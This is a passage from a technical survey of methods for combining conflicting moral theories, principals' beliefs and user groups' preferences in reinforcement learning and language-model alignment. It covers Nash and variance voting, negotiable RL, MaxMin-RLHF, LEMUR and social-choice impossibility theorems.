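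With only one decision, a subagent has no reason to save any of its budget, so each spends all of it on its favourite action and the theory with the higher credence wins. For example, an agent with a 49% credence in utilitarianism would let the trolley hit ten people.

Nash voting also refuses compromises. In another version, the agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, or divert it onto a track with two people:

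| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting is a natural compromise when *X* is large, since it is nearly the best option for utilitarianism and far from the worst for deontology. Apart from small artefacts, the trained agent never chose it, because the subagent for the theory with the higher credence can outvote any alternative to that theory's preferred option. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the subagents against opponents whose preferences varied at random, the agent sometimes chose the compromise, which suggests that the failure to compromise comes partly from subagents knowing their opponents' preferences too well.

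### Variance voting

Variance voting removes the chance to vote tactically. The system calculates each theory's votes directly from its Q-values, after putting them on a common scale. If there are *k* actions and $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of theory *i*'s Q-values in state *s*, the spread of the theory's preferences is

$$\sigma_i^2=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\frac1k\sum_a\big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

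and the agent takes the action with the largest value of

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in theory *i*. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies $\sigma_i$ by ten, so the votes don't change.

The method responds to stakes because it averages the spread over states. If it measured the spread separately in each state, every choice between two actions would count equally for every theory. Suppose that each trolley problem is a single choice and *X* is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. Averaged over these problems, the spread is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. Utilitarianism's preference for diverting becomes (*X* − 1)/2.6, and deontology's preference for doing nothing is always 1/0.5 = 2. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley when *X* is above about 6.2. The drawback is that this threshold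 depends on the mix of situations. If the agent often met trolleys heading for a hundred people, utilitarianism would have less influence over those heading for ten.

Variance voting also leads to the compromise in the problem with the large man. By the same calculation, when *X* = 10, the agent diverts the trolley at any utilitarian credence between about 14% and 80%. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents also diverted it when the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as *X* grew.

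The method fails when an option is added that no theory would choose. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" action that harms a large number of people. It scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so neither theory would choose it. But it makes the spread of utilitarianism's scores far larger, which shrinks utilitarianism's votes on everything else. With ten people on the track, the utilitarian credence needed to divert the trolley rises from about 37% to about 78% in the simplified calculation. The trained agent also did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley, while Nash voting was unaffected. Removing options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but the problem would return if even a theory with a tiny credence favored doomsday. There may be no complete fix, because of the same impossibility theorem that was a problem for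 the rabbit's arbitrator.

The agent's behavior also depends on how it learns its Q-values. In a version where the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man, lying without pushing is pointless under utilitarianism and wrong under deontology. An agent trained by Q-learning often lied and then didn't push. Its utilitarian Q-values for lying were calculated as if it would go on to push the man, but deontology then outvoted the push. Training with Sarsa instead removed this overestimate, which is the same one that left Pac-Boy waiting in the maze.

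Variance voting can also make an agent switch back and forth between theories. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which following either theory's first choice leads to a state where the stakes are higher under that theory. This increases the theory's spread and weakens its vote, so the agent switches to the other theory's choice, and then the same thing happens in reverse. They suggest that a randomised policy would stop the switching, but they did not test one.

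The trained agents illustrate how the procedures behave, but not how often each problem would arise. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each experiment once, in very small worlds. Nash voting was often unstable, and when it was, they showed the result they judged closest to an equilibrium instead of the final one.

### A parliament of moral theories

Philosophers proposed settling moral uncertainty by negotiation before anyone trained agents to do it. In the parliamentary model, each moral theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person who is uncertain should do what the parliament decides. Bostrom (2009), who developed the idea with Toby Ord, called it a kind of metaphor that was "a bit under-determined" but seemed to get things roughly right.

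The outcome depends heavily on the parliament's rules. Under majority rule, a theory with 51% of the delegates never has to bargain, and Nash voting behaves the same way in a single trolley problem. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour proportional chances voting, where an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They also show that other approaches to moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments with different rules.

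A lottery gives the delegates a reason to compromise. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and three actions score (0, 100), (99, 99) and (100, 0) under them. If each theory's delegates vote for their favourite, the expected score under each theory is 50, and the middle action never wins. If the delegates can negotiate first, they can agree on the middle action and each side gets 99. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that voting by lottery is dangerous without negotiation. A theory with a credence of 0.1% might favour shutting down the internet for ever, and an agent that held a new lottery at every step would almost certainly do it eventually.

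Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, turn to the theory of bargaining to make the model more precise. The Nash product is the best-known bargaining rule, and it too can ignore stakes. Suppose two theories disagree about two actions, and the agent takes the first with probability *p*. If the alternative to agreement is each theory's worst action, the theories gain $p\,g_1$ and $(1-p)\,g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are their stakes. With the credences as exponents, the rule maximises

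$$(p\,g_1)^{C_1}\,\big((1-p)\,g_2\big)^{C_2}$$

The best *p* is $C_1$, whatever the stakes. But when there are several issues to settle at once, a theory's delegates can concede an issue that matters little to them in return for support on one that matters more.

Bargaining between delegates can also cause problems in the parliamentary model. The forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* tried to formalise the model and asked what would happen if delegates blackmailed each other or got into prisoner's dilemmas. Ecoffet and Lehman similarly worry that under Nash voting, a subagent might learn to create emergencies for a rival theory so that the rival uses up its votes. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is a book-length treatment of the wider subject.

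### Principals who disagree about the facts

When the conflicting reward functions belong to people, those people may also have different beliefs about what will happen. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two principals, such as a couple with a domestic robot or two nations that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. The principals choose the agent's policy together in advance, and they still disagree about what will happen even though they know each other's beliefs.

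His example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

If they always share the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they instead agree that Alice gets all of a red cake. She gains 10 if the cake is red, which she thinks is 90% likely, so she expects to gain 9. Bob loses 20 if it is red, but he thinks this is only 10% likely, so he expects to lose 2. If they also agree that Bob gets all of a green cake, he expects to gain 9 and Alice expects to lose 2. Each then expects 20 + 9 − 2 = 27.

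A robot that always gives the principals the same weights can't carry out this agreement. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot shares the cake whatever its colour. Above 2/3 it always gives Alice the cake, and below 1/3 it always gives it to Bob. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, sharing the cake ties with giving it all to one principal, but the other principal still expects at most 20.

Critch proves that a Pareto-efficient policy has to change the weights as the agent observes the world. At each step, the agent maximises

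$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2\,P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the starting weights and $P_j(o)$ is the probability that principal *j*'s beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given its actions. The agent uses each principal's own beliefs to calculate that principal's expected utility, $\mathbb{E}_j[U_j]$.

Suppose the starting weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the cake is red. Multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave to red gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Dividing both by their sum gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for sharing it and 3 for giving it all to Bob, so she gets it. If she were right about a second event with the same probabilities, her weight would rise to about 0.99.

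This fits the earlier result that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. That sum has fixed weights, but it evaluates the whole policy before anything happens, using each principal's own probabilities. Those probabilities are still in the sum when the agent acts, and they shift the weights. The proof uses an imaginary problem in which a hidden coin toss decides whether the agent is in Alice's world, where her beliefs are true and her utility counts, or in Bob's. The best policy for this problem updates the probability of each world by Bayes' rule. If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the agent maximises the fixed weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi had recommended.

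Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, ran such an agent on a grid with two goals. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would fail. When every move succeeded, the agent set off for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success had multiplied the odds in favour of the first principal by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes had raised them about sixfold.

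In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so that principal's weight fell permanently to zero. A principal who claims to be certain can therefore lose all influence after one event they had ruled out. The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it independently. A referee noted in the reviews NIPS published in 2018 that the agent plans from models it already has and learns nothing from rewards.

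### Fair, or only agreed in advance?

The cake agreement isn't necessarily fair just because both principals would sign it. Suppose a neutral observer thinks the cake will be red with probability *p*. By the observer's estimate, the agreement is worth 30*p* to Alice and 30(1 − *p*) to Bob. The total is 30, compared with 40 for sharing, and at least one of the two values is 15 or less. Alice and Bob can both expect 27 only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake.

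This may not matter for a bet between well-informed adults, but it matters more when a shared system serves people over many years, because a principal who made poor predictions loses influence over unrelated decisions. Making better predictions doesn't give someone's interests a greater moral claim. Another NIPS referee doubted that people would accept such an agreement, since they often prefer a fair result to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

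The losing side also has a reason to back out. Desai and colleagues calculated the expected reward of the second principal, the losing side in the grid experiment, at each point. It fell sharply when the agent turned towards goal 1, and they note that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals still uphold them after the bets are settled.

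The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, since even a policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-efficient. Critch leaves the choice of weights to bargaining, where it would depend partly on what each principal could get without an agreement.

### When principals misreport what they want or believe

Bargaining over the weights gives principals a reason to lie. In Critch's example, Alice overstates how well she could do without Bob so that he offers her a higher starting weight. She might also misstate her beliefs to exaggerate how much the agent's decisions affect her.

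The cake example shows that the shifting weights don't remove the problem. One of the NIPS referees thought they would, because principals gain influence by supplying a model that predicts well. But suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob is honest, and Alice says she is only 50% sure that the cake will be red.

| | Alice's weight if red | Alice's weight if green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
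|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 27 |
| Alice reports 50% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 29 | 18 |

Her weight after a red cake is still above 2/3, so she gets all of it. After a green cake her weight is now just above 1/3, so the robot shares the cake instead of giving it to Bob. By her real beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects 18, which is less than he would get by always sharing. The rule rewards a principal for predicting what happened, but a principal who is sure of her prediction can understate her confidence to lose less if she is wrong.

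Variance voting has a similar weakness if it combines people's preferences instead of theories'. Ecoffet and Lehman note that a system can calculate a theory's preferences directly, while getting people to reveal theirs is hard. In the problem with the large man, suppose the credences are equal and a person with deontological views claims that diverting the trolley and pushing the man are equally bad, both at −4. This concentrates their voting power on doing nothing. With *X* = 5, the agent does nothing under the simplified calculation, but it would have diverted the trolley if the person had been honest. With *X* = 10, the lie backfires and the agent pushes the man.

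Since the 1970s, economists have studied how to design rules that make it in people's interest to be honest, and Critch suggests starting from their work. The payments in a road-maintenance tender follow one such rule, but it is less obvious how to apply such payments to two nations that share an AI system.

### Who counts as a principal

All these methods begin with a list of principals. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that drawing up the list is itself part of the problem. He distinguishes between people who build, run, use or profit from a system and people it affects, and thinks the most serious conflicts arise when the two groups are different. In predictive policing, for example, a model trained on past arrests leads police to send more officers to areas they already policed heavily. The residents bear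 the consequences but have the least power to correct the model.

LaCroix also expects the problem to grow as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied groups of people. He presents this as a claim about the problem's structure, not a theorem. He thinks AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was comparatively easy to align because its task is narrow and few people have a direct stake in it. The more people are involved, the fewer preferences they all share, until only ideas as general as justice or welfare remain, and these are too vague to train a system on.

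He concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, in which institutions have to keep negotiating whose interests count and how much. This conclusion addresses a problem that Critch's theorem can't capture, which is that a policy can be Pareto-efficient for everyone on the list while harming people left off it. It doesn't supply the starting weights that the theorem leaves open.

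## Training one language model on several groups' preferences

The people who judge a chatbot's responses often disagree. The standard method pools their judgements to learn one reward function. Newer methods use a separate reward function for each group or for each quality of a response, and some set the trade-off between these functions only when the model is used.

### From comparisons to a single reward

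Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. The language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict people's choices.
3. The language model learns to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The reward model usually assumes that a person picks response A over response B with probability

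$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

where *r* is the score. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and only the gap between the two scores matters. If 70% of people pick A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The third step can turn this majority into near-unanimity. Let β be the strength of the penalty, and suppose the model originally wrote A and B equally often. The policy that best balances score and penalty writes A more often than B by a factor of $e^{0.85/\beta}$. At β = 1 the model writes A 70% of the time, but at β = 0.1 this rises to 99.98%, so the 30% who prefer B almost never see it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but is designed to reach the same policy.

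The pooled reward also ignores most of the information about how much people care. Suppose the question is whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and two groups value three possible answers as follows:

| | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 10 | 0 | **7.0** | 0 |
| Expand with exemptions | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | **6** |
| Keep current access | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 1 |

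Broad expansion has the highest average value, though choosing exemptions instead would lower the majority's value by 3 and raise the minority's by 6. If the minority's value for broad expansion fell to −100, the average for that answer would fall to −23, but the comparisons wouldn't change because the minority already ranked it last. If people always pick the answer they prefer and compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by the share of comparisons each one wins (70%, 50% and 30%). This is the Borda rule from voting theory. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) lists it among the known limits of RLHF. People choose less consistently when they hardly care, so real data contain some information about the strength of preferences.

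### Is one number enough?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that an agent could acquire every ability associated with intelligence by maximising a single reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that maximises food has to perceive, remember and plan. They also argued that one number can represent many kinds of goal, including weighted combinations of objectives and risk aversion. Their case looks strongest when an agent has to act, because it can do only one thing at a time and so must rank its options, and a consistent ranking can usually be written as a single scale.

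Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that reward should have several components, partly so that agents can adapt quickly when priorities change. They also thought a single reward was too dangerous a basis for powerful systems, even if it can produce intelligent behaviour in some cases.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, make a related objection to weighted sums, which let a high score on one objective hide a serious violation of another. Suppose one response scores 10 for helpfulness and −6 for privacy, while a more careful one scores 3 and 0. The response that breaches privacy then has the higher total, 4 to 3. A privacy penalty of 1,000 instead of 6 would reverse the ranking, so the objection applies to badly chosen sums rather than to single numbers in general. A larger penalty wouldn't address their other objection,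 that nobody can tell from the total afterwards whether the model gave up usefulness for safety or safety for usefulness.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Silver and colleagues ask what could produce intelligence, while Vamplew and colleagues also ask what would make it safe and adaptable. When the rewards belong to different groups, a single number can express any compromise the designer has already chosen. Keeping the rewards separate lets people choose or revise the compromise later and see which groups lose by it.

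### Three aims for a model with divided users

Pluralistic alignment means training or steering AI systems to serve people whose values differ. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question about car-free streets:

- Overton pluralism means showing the range of reasonable answers. The model should present broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and the case for current access. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable.
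- Steerable pluralism means following a given perspective. If a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, its answer should do so faithfully.
- Distributional pluralism means matching a population. If 50%, 30% and 20% of people hold the three positions, the model should give them in those proportions.

A model can meet one aim and fail the others. It might present all three positions but give a stereotype when someone asks for a particular group's view. Matching the proportion of people who hold each position is useful for simulating a survey, but an opinion picked at random is little help to a user who wants advice.

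A model can also be right about the overall average but far off for each group. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that reverses the two groups predicts 20% and 80%. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want anyone who claims that a model is pluralistic to state whose preferences it should match. They sorted 29 papers by aim and by reference population, counting a paper more than once if it tested several combinations. Of the 38 entries, 18 concerned distributions, 16 steering and only four the range of answers.

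### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward when preferences are diverse. They propose to learn a mixture of reward models instead. The fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each set of choices and refitting the reward models to match. Training then looks for the policy π that is best for the worst-off group:

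$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\, D(\pi,\pi_0)$$

Here $r_u$ is group *u*'s reward and *D* measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, $\pi_0$. In the car-free example, this rule selects expansion with exemptions. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on the small model GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B, and report that it worked when preferences were diverse.

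The egalitarian rule compares reward levels between groups, but a group's choices between responses determine only the gaps between its rewards. Adding 10 to all of the minority's rewards leaves every predicted choice the same. The minimum reward for broad expansion then rises from 0 to 10, while the minimum for exemptions is 7, so the rule selects the majority's favourite. A designer could set each group's zero at the reward it gets from the untrained model, which would serve as a no-agreement point. The gaps may not be comparable between groups either, because a group that chooses very consistently gets larger gaps in its reward model even if it doesn't care more.

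According to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation.

### A reward model for each teacher

Some designers don't choose a compromise during training at all. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, train a set of policies and let each person pick one. They tested the method on simulated robots and a spacecraft rather than on a language model, but it learns rewards from comparisons in the same way as RLHF:

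1. The agent explores without any task, to collect varied behaviour.
2. Each teacher compares pairs of short clips, and a separate reward model learns from each teacher's choices.
3. Six policies learn from weighted sums of the teachers' rewards, each with its own weights.
4. The system adjusts the weights to spread the policies over the available trade-offs, and the teachers give more feedback as training continues.

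All six policies learn from one shared store of experience. Whenever a reward model changes, the system recalculates the old rewards in the store.

In most experiments, the teachers were computer programs with conflicting preferences. In one task, the first teacher rewarded a simulated cheetah for running fast and the second rewarded a slow, energy-saving gait. In another, a robot arm had to close a drawer, and one teacher rewarded progress while the other rewarded smooth, low-effort movement. Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with an agent that had access to the teachers' true rewards. Across four tasks, LEMUR came closer to this agent than any other method did. Two simpler agents barely improved: one that learned a single reward model from all the teachers' pooled choices, and one that maximised the average of separately learned rewards.

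Adikari and colleagues take this as evidence against combining conflicting rewards into one number, but the test favoured methods with several policies. For each teacher, they counted the best result from any policy in the set, so LEMUR could satisfy each teacher with a different policy, while an agent with one policy had to satisfy both at once. Removing the shared store of experience also hurt performance more than removing any other component they tested, so separate reward models don't explain all of LEMUR's advantage.

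A fairer baseline also had six policies but pooled the teachers' feedback into one reward model. The comparison used hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies performs well and covers a wide range of trade-offs. Keeping the teachers' feedback separate clearly helped on one of the four tasks, a hopping robot, where LEMUR scored 3.67 million and the baseline 2.27 million. On the other three tasks, the difference was within one standard deviation, and the baseline's average was higher on two.

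LEMUR did reasonably well when up to 15% of the teachers' answers were wrong, and it also worked with three or four teachers. It used 3,900 comparisons per teacher by default, though 260 were enough for adequate policies. The main version was also given each teacher's weights for the underlying objectives, but a version without them still found good compromises.

Two of the researchers then acted as teachers and made 200 comparisons each, in under half an hour. The cheetah took long, bounding strides when trained only on the first teacher's choices, but crouched and covered less ground when trained only on the second's. LEMUR's set included a gait between the two. This shows that the method can learn from people, but both teachers knew how it worked, and neither had a real stake in the result.

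### Letting one objective lose for a while

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, keep a single policy and change how it learns from conflicting rewards. They describe their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, as a negotiation between players, which are qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, each scored by a reward model. These players don't learn or make offers, so the negotiation is a formula for weighting their scores.

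The method estimates an advantage $A_k$ for each objective *k* at every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. The weighted sum of these advantages can be zero even when each advantage alone would change the model substantially. For example, suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have weights of 0.5 each, and a token has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. The sum is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the model learns nothing from that token.

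Tan and colleagues shrink the losing objective's share if the other objectives gain enough. They multiply its advantage by

$$m_k=\frac{2}{1+e^{S_k/\tau}}$$

where $S_k$ is the other objectives' combined gain. With two objectives, it is simply the other one's advantage. The setting τ determines how sharply the penalty falls. At τ = 0.05, a gain of 1 reduces $m_k$ almost to zero, so the sum becomes 0.5 and the model learns to write the token more often. When the others gain nothing, $m_k$ is 1 and the loss counts in full.

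They prove that this still updates the model where a weighted sum would not, if the objectives that gain are dominant. Under further assumptions, training settles at a point where little such gain remains. A weighted sum also stops changing when it has found the best available compromise, so the first result doesn't show that the new direction leads anywhere better. The evidence for better compromises comes from the experiments.

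In the main one, Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on human conversations with equal weights for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then scored the responses:

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |
| Better of two models trained on one reward | 5.79 | 8.47 | 7.13 |
| Updates that aim to improve every objective | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
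| Reward levels written into the prompt | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| Averaged parameters of separately trained models | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |

A model trained on one reward did better than all three established multi-objective methods, so those methods were weak baselines. The scores for Pareto-Lenient Consensus had a standard deviation of 2.53 across test questions, which doesn't measure how much the average would vary between training runs. The method also did well with three objectives and on a second dataset, where its hypervolume was 31.7% higher than that of the prompt-based method. Without the lenient formula, training levelled off at lower rewards.

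Leniency could be dangerous if the players were groups of people. Suppose a token has an advantage of 0.1 for one group and −1 for another. An ordinary sum with equal weights gives −0.45, which discourages the token. The lenient sum is −0.07 at τ = 0.05 and +0.05 at τ = 0.01. At the lower setting, the model therefore learns to write the token even though one group loses ten times what the other gains. In the researchers' tests with humour and helpfulness, these two settings gave the best combined scores. With several groups, the formula lets the groups that gain override the one that loses, which is nearly the opposite of protecting the worst-off. Tan and colleagues expect such losses to be temporary, but no rule guarantees that the losing group will be compensated.

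### When users need a dial

Another approach gives users a setting, such as a balance between helpfulness and brevity. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, studied when such a setting is useful. They used MODPO, a version of DPO for two objectives. If $g_1$ is how much more helpful one response is than another, and $g_2$ is its advantage on the second objective, training shifts the model's preference between the two responses in proportion to

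$$w\,g_1+(1-w)\,g_2$$

Suppose a long response scores 2 points higher than a short one on helpfulness and 1 point lower on brevity, and the weights are *w* for helpfulness and 1 − *w* for brevity. At *w* = 0.8 the weighted difference is 1.4, so training moves the model towards the long response, while at *w* = 0.2 it is −0.4 and training favours the short one. Each value of *w* requires its own training run, although each run changes only a small set of added parameters.

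Tsoi and Dönmez used two measures to look for signs of conflict before this training. The conflict rate is the share of response pairs on which the two objectives favour different responses. The correlation measures whether the starting model's better answers for one objective are also better for the other. The table compares both measures with the results of training. Helpfulness is always the first objective.

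| Second objective | Scores from | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | people | 0.98 | 3% | all |
| Coherence | people | 0.91 | 7% | all |
| Complexity | people | 0.10 | 20% | two of five |
| Longer answers | people | −0.16 | 23% | only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | people | 0.16 | 77% | none |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | none |
| Following instructions | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | none |
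| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | none |

On the data scored by people, the measures mostly predicted the outcome. Helpfulness and correctness improved together at every weight, so Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that offering users a dial between them would be "a false choice". Helpfulness and brevity did need a dial.

The measures failed on the data scored by GPT-4, where the second objective got worse at every weight despite high correlations. Much of this apparent conflict may come from long, repetitive responses. Some models averaged about 970 words per response, and over 95% of their responses repeated a sequence of four tokens. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked such repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, while scores on the human-rated data barely moved. They can't say whether the answers improved or the scoring model just gives repetitive text lower scores. A designer who relied on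 the original scores might have offered users a choice between honesty and helpfulness when the problem was long, repetitive responses.

In a separate test, Tsoi and Dönmez examined whether a few trained models could cover the weights in between. They trained models to balance helpfulness against harmlessness at six weights, then compared two shortcuts with models trained directly at five other weights. Using the nearest of the six models gave an average gap of 1.69 points. Averaging the parameters of the two neighbouring models reduced the gap to 1.14, although the averaged model was far from the target at *w* = 0.9. Neither shortcut reliably matched direct training. They trained each model only once and took all the scores from reward models.

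Adjustable weights on a model's objectives are based on the assumption that people want the same things in different proportions. They can also let a user reduce the weight on harmlessness, so someone has to decide which settings to allow.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, let users change the weights on the objectives without retraining. Their language model has one shared body and a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. At each step, every head scores all possible next tokens, and the system adds the scores using the user's weights. This is close to how an arbitrator adds up subagents' Q-values, and it has a similar problem with scale. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and one head gives the first a 90% chance while another gives it 20%. Equal weights produce 60% rather than the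 average of 55%, because the more confident head has a larger gap between its scores. The heads also share most of their parameters, so training has already settled part of the conflict before a user chooses any weights.

### Consulting community models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) combines a large general language model with a pool of smaller ones, each trained on text that represents a community or perspective. The smaller models write comments, which the system uses differently depending on the aim. To show a range of views, the large model summarises the comments. To follow one perspective, it selects the most suitable comment. To match a population's answers, the system combines the answer probabilities that result from the different comments.

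Adding a community requires only another small model, and the main model can be one whose parameters are not public. If the main model has hundreds of billions of parameters and each community model has 7 billion, the added computation is modest. Finding text that represents a community is harder, especially for people who belong to several. The main model also strongly influences the result, because it selects what to include in a summary and which comment fits a request. If its training favours the majority, it may underrate a minority's comment even though the minority has its own model.

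### Several learners or several rewards?

Most of these designs have several reward functions but no competition between learners.

| Design | What stays separate | Who settles the conflict, and when | What learns to act or write |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | a reward model for each group | the designer's rule, during training | one policy |
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | a reward model for each quality | a formula, at each training update | one policy |
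| LEMUR | a reward model for each teacher | each person, by choosing a policy after training | six policies, used one at a time |
| MODPO | data for one objective, a reward model for the other | the user, by choosing a weight after training | one policy for each weight |
| Shen and colleagues' model | an output head for each objective | partly training, partly the user's weights | one shared body with several heads |
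| Modular Pluralism | a language model for each community | the main model, when it answers | several models that contribute to one answer |

A reward model learns to predict choices, but it doesn't act, so it can't bargain or adapt to a rival. LEMUR's six policies are separate learners, but each optimizes a mixture of all the teachers' rewards, and they share experience, which helps them all learn. The heads in Shen and colleagues' model are most like subagents sharing a robot body, because each learns its own objective and all of them influence every token. *Modular Pluralism* has several learners, but its community models learn from different texts rather than from rewards of their own.

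Training one model on several groups' preferences makes conflicts easier to control than in a Markov game, because the designer can see all the rewards and no learner can exploit another. But people can still misreport their preferences, and under MaxMin-RLHF a group gains by appearing worse off than it is.

### Does social choice theory rule this out?

The impossibility theorem that limited the rabbit's arbitrator also applies to rules that combine people's rankings of responses.

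*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) also uses another theorem, by the economist Amartya Sen, which doesn't need the condition about irrelevant alternatives. In Sen's example, two men disagree about who should read a scandalous novel. One is a prude, who would most like nobody to read it but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he himself reads it, nobody reading it beats the prude reading it, and the other man reading it beats nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it. Each option therefore loses to another, so none is best.

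The paper replaces the readers with two people who train a model, and the novel with three statements about a political party. A single ranking of the statements can't always respect both people's private choices and follow every unanimous preference. Giving each user a steerable model protects the private choices, but the result can still go against a preference that everyone shares. In Sen's case, when each man chooses for himself, the prude doesn't read the novel and the other man does, though both would prefer that only the prude read it.

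Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, attribute the failure of universal moral alignment to a structural limit of the goal itself, and recommend methods that make disagreement visible. Libert and colleagues go further, calling fair alignment with many stakeholders in a single system "impossible as such" and citing a separate manuscript for the argument. Whether this is true depends on what "fair" requires. The impossibility theorems show that certain sets of conditions can't all hold in every possible case, but not that every compromise is unfair or that the groups using a particular system have preferences that cause a contradiction.

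Libert and colleagues still accept one requirement, that the system should choose an option if every stakeholder prefers it and every relevant authority permits it. They tested nine frontier models on this and three other consistency requirements in three simulated dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical spill without a manager's approval. No model met all four requirements in every dilemma. Rewording a situation without changing anything morally relevant shifted how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. A model this erratic might not apply a compromise between groups consistently, even if the compromise were the right one.

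*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that the theorems matter even if current systems make only small decisions, because a chain of small decisions can do considerable harm. It adds that the same tensions already affect bureaucracies and decision-support software.

Another reply to Arrow's theorem is to replace the fixed rule with discussion. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), pairs of language-model agents debated how to divide scarce resources among eight patients, with one agent in each pair aligned to an ethical view. In several cases, the final agreement met the researchers' standards of fairness although neither agent's first proposal had. The 600 debates suggest that discussion can find compromises neither side first proposed. The theorem still applies, though, because a procedure that turns preferences into decisions is itself a rule.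 Discussion must therefore also give up one of the theorem's conditions or use information beyond the rankings.

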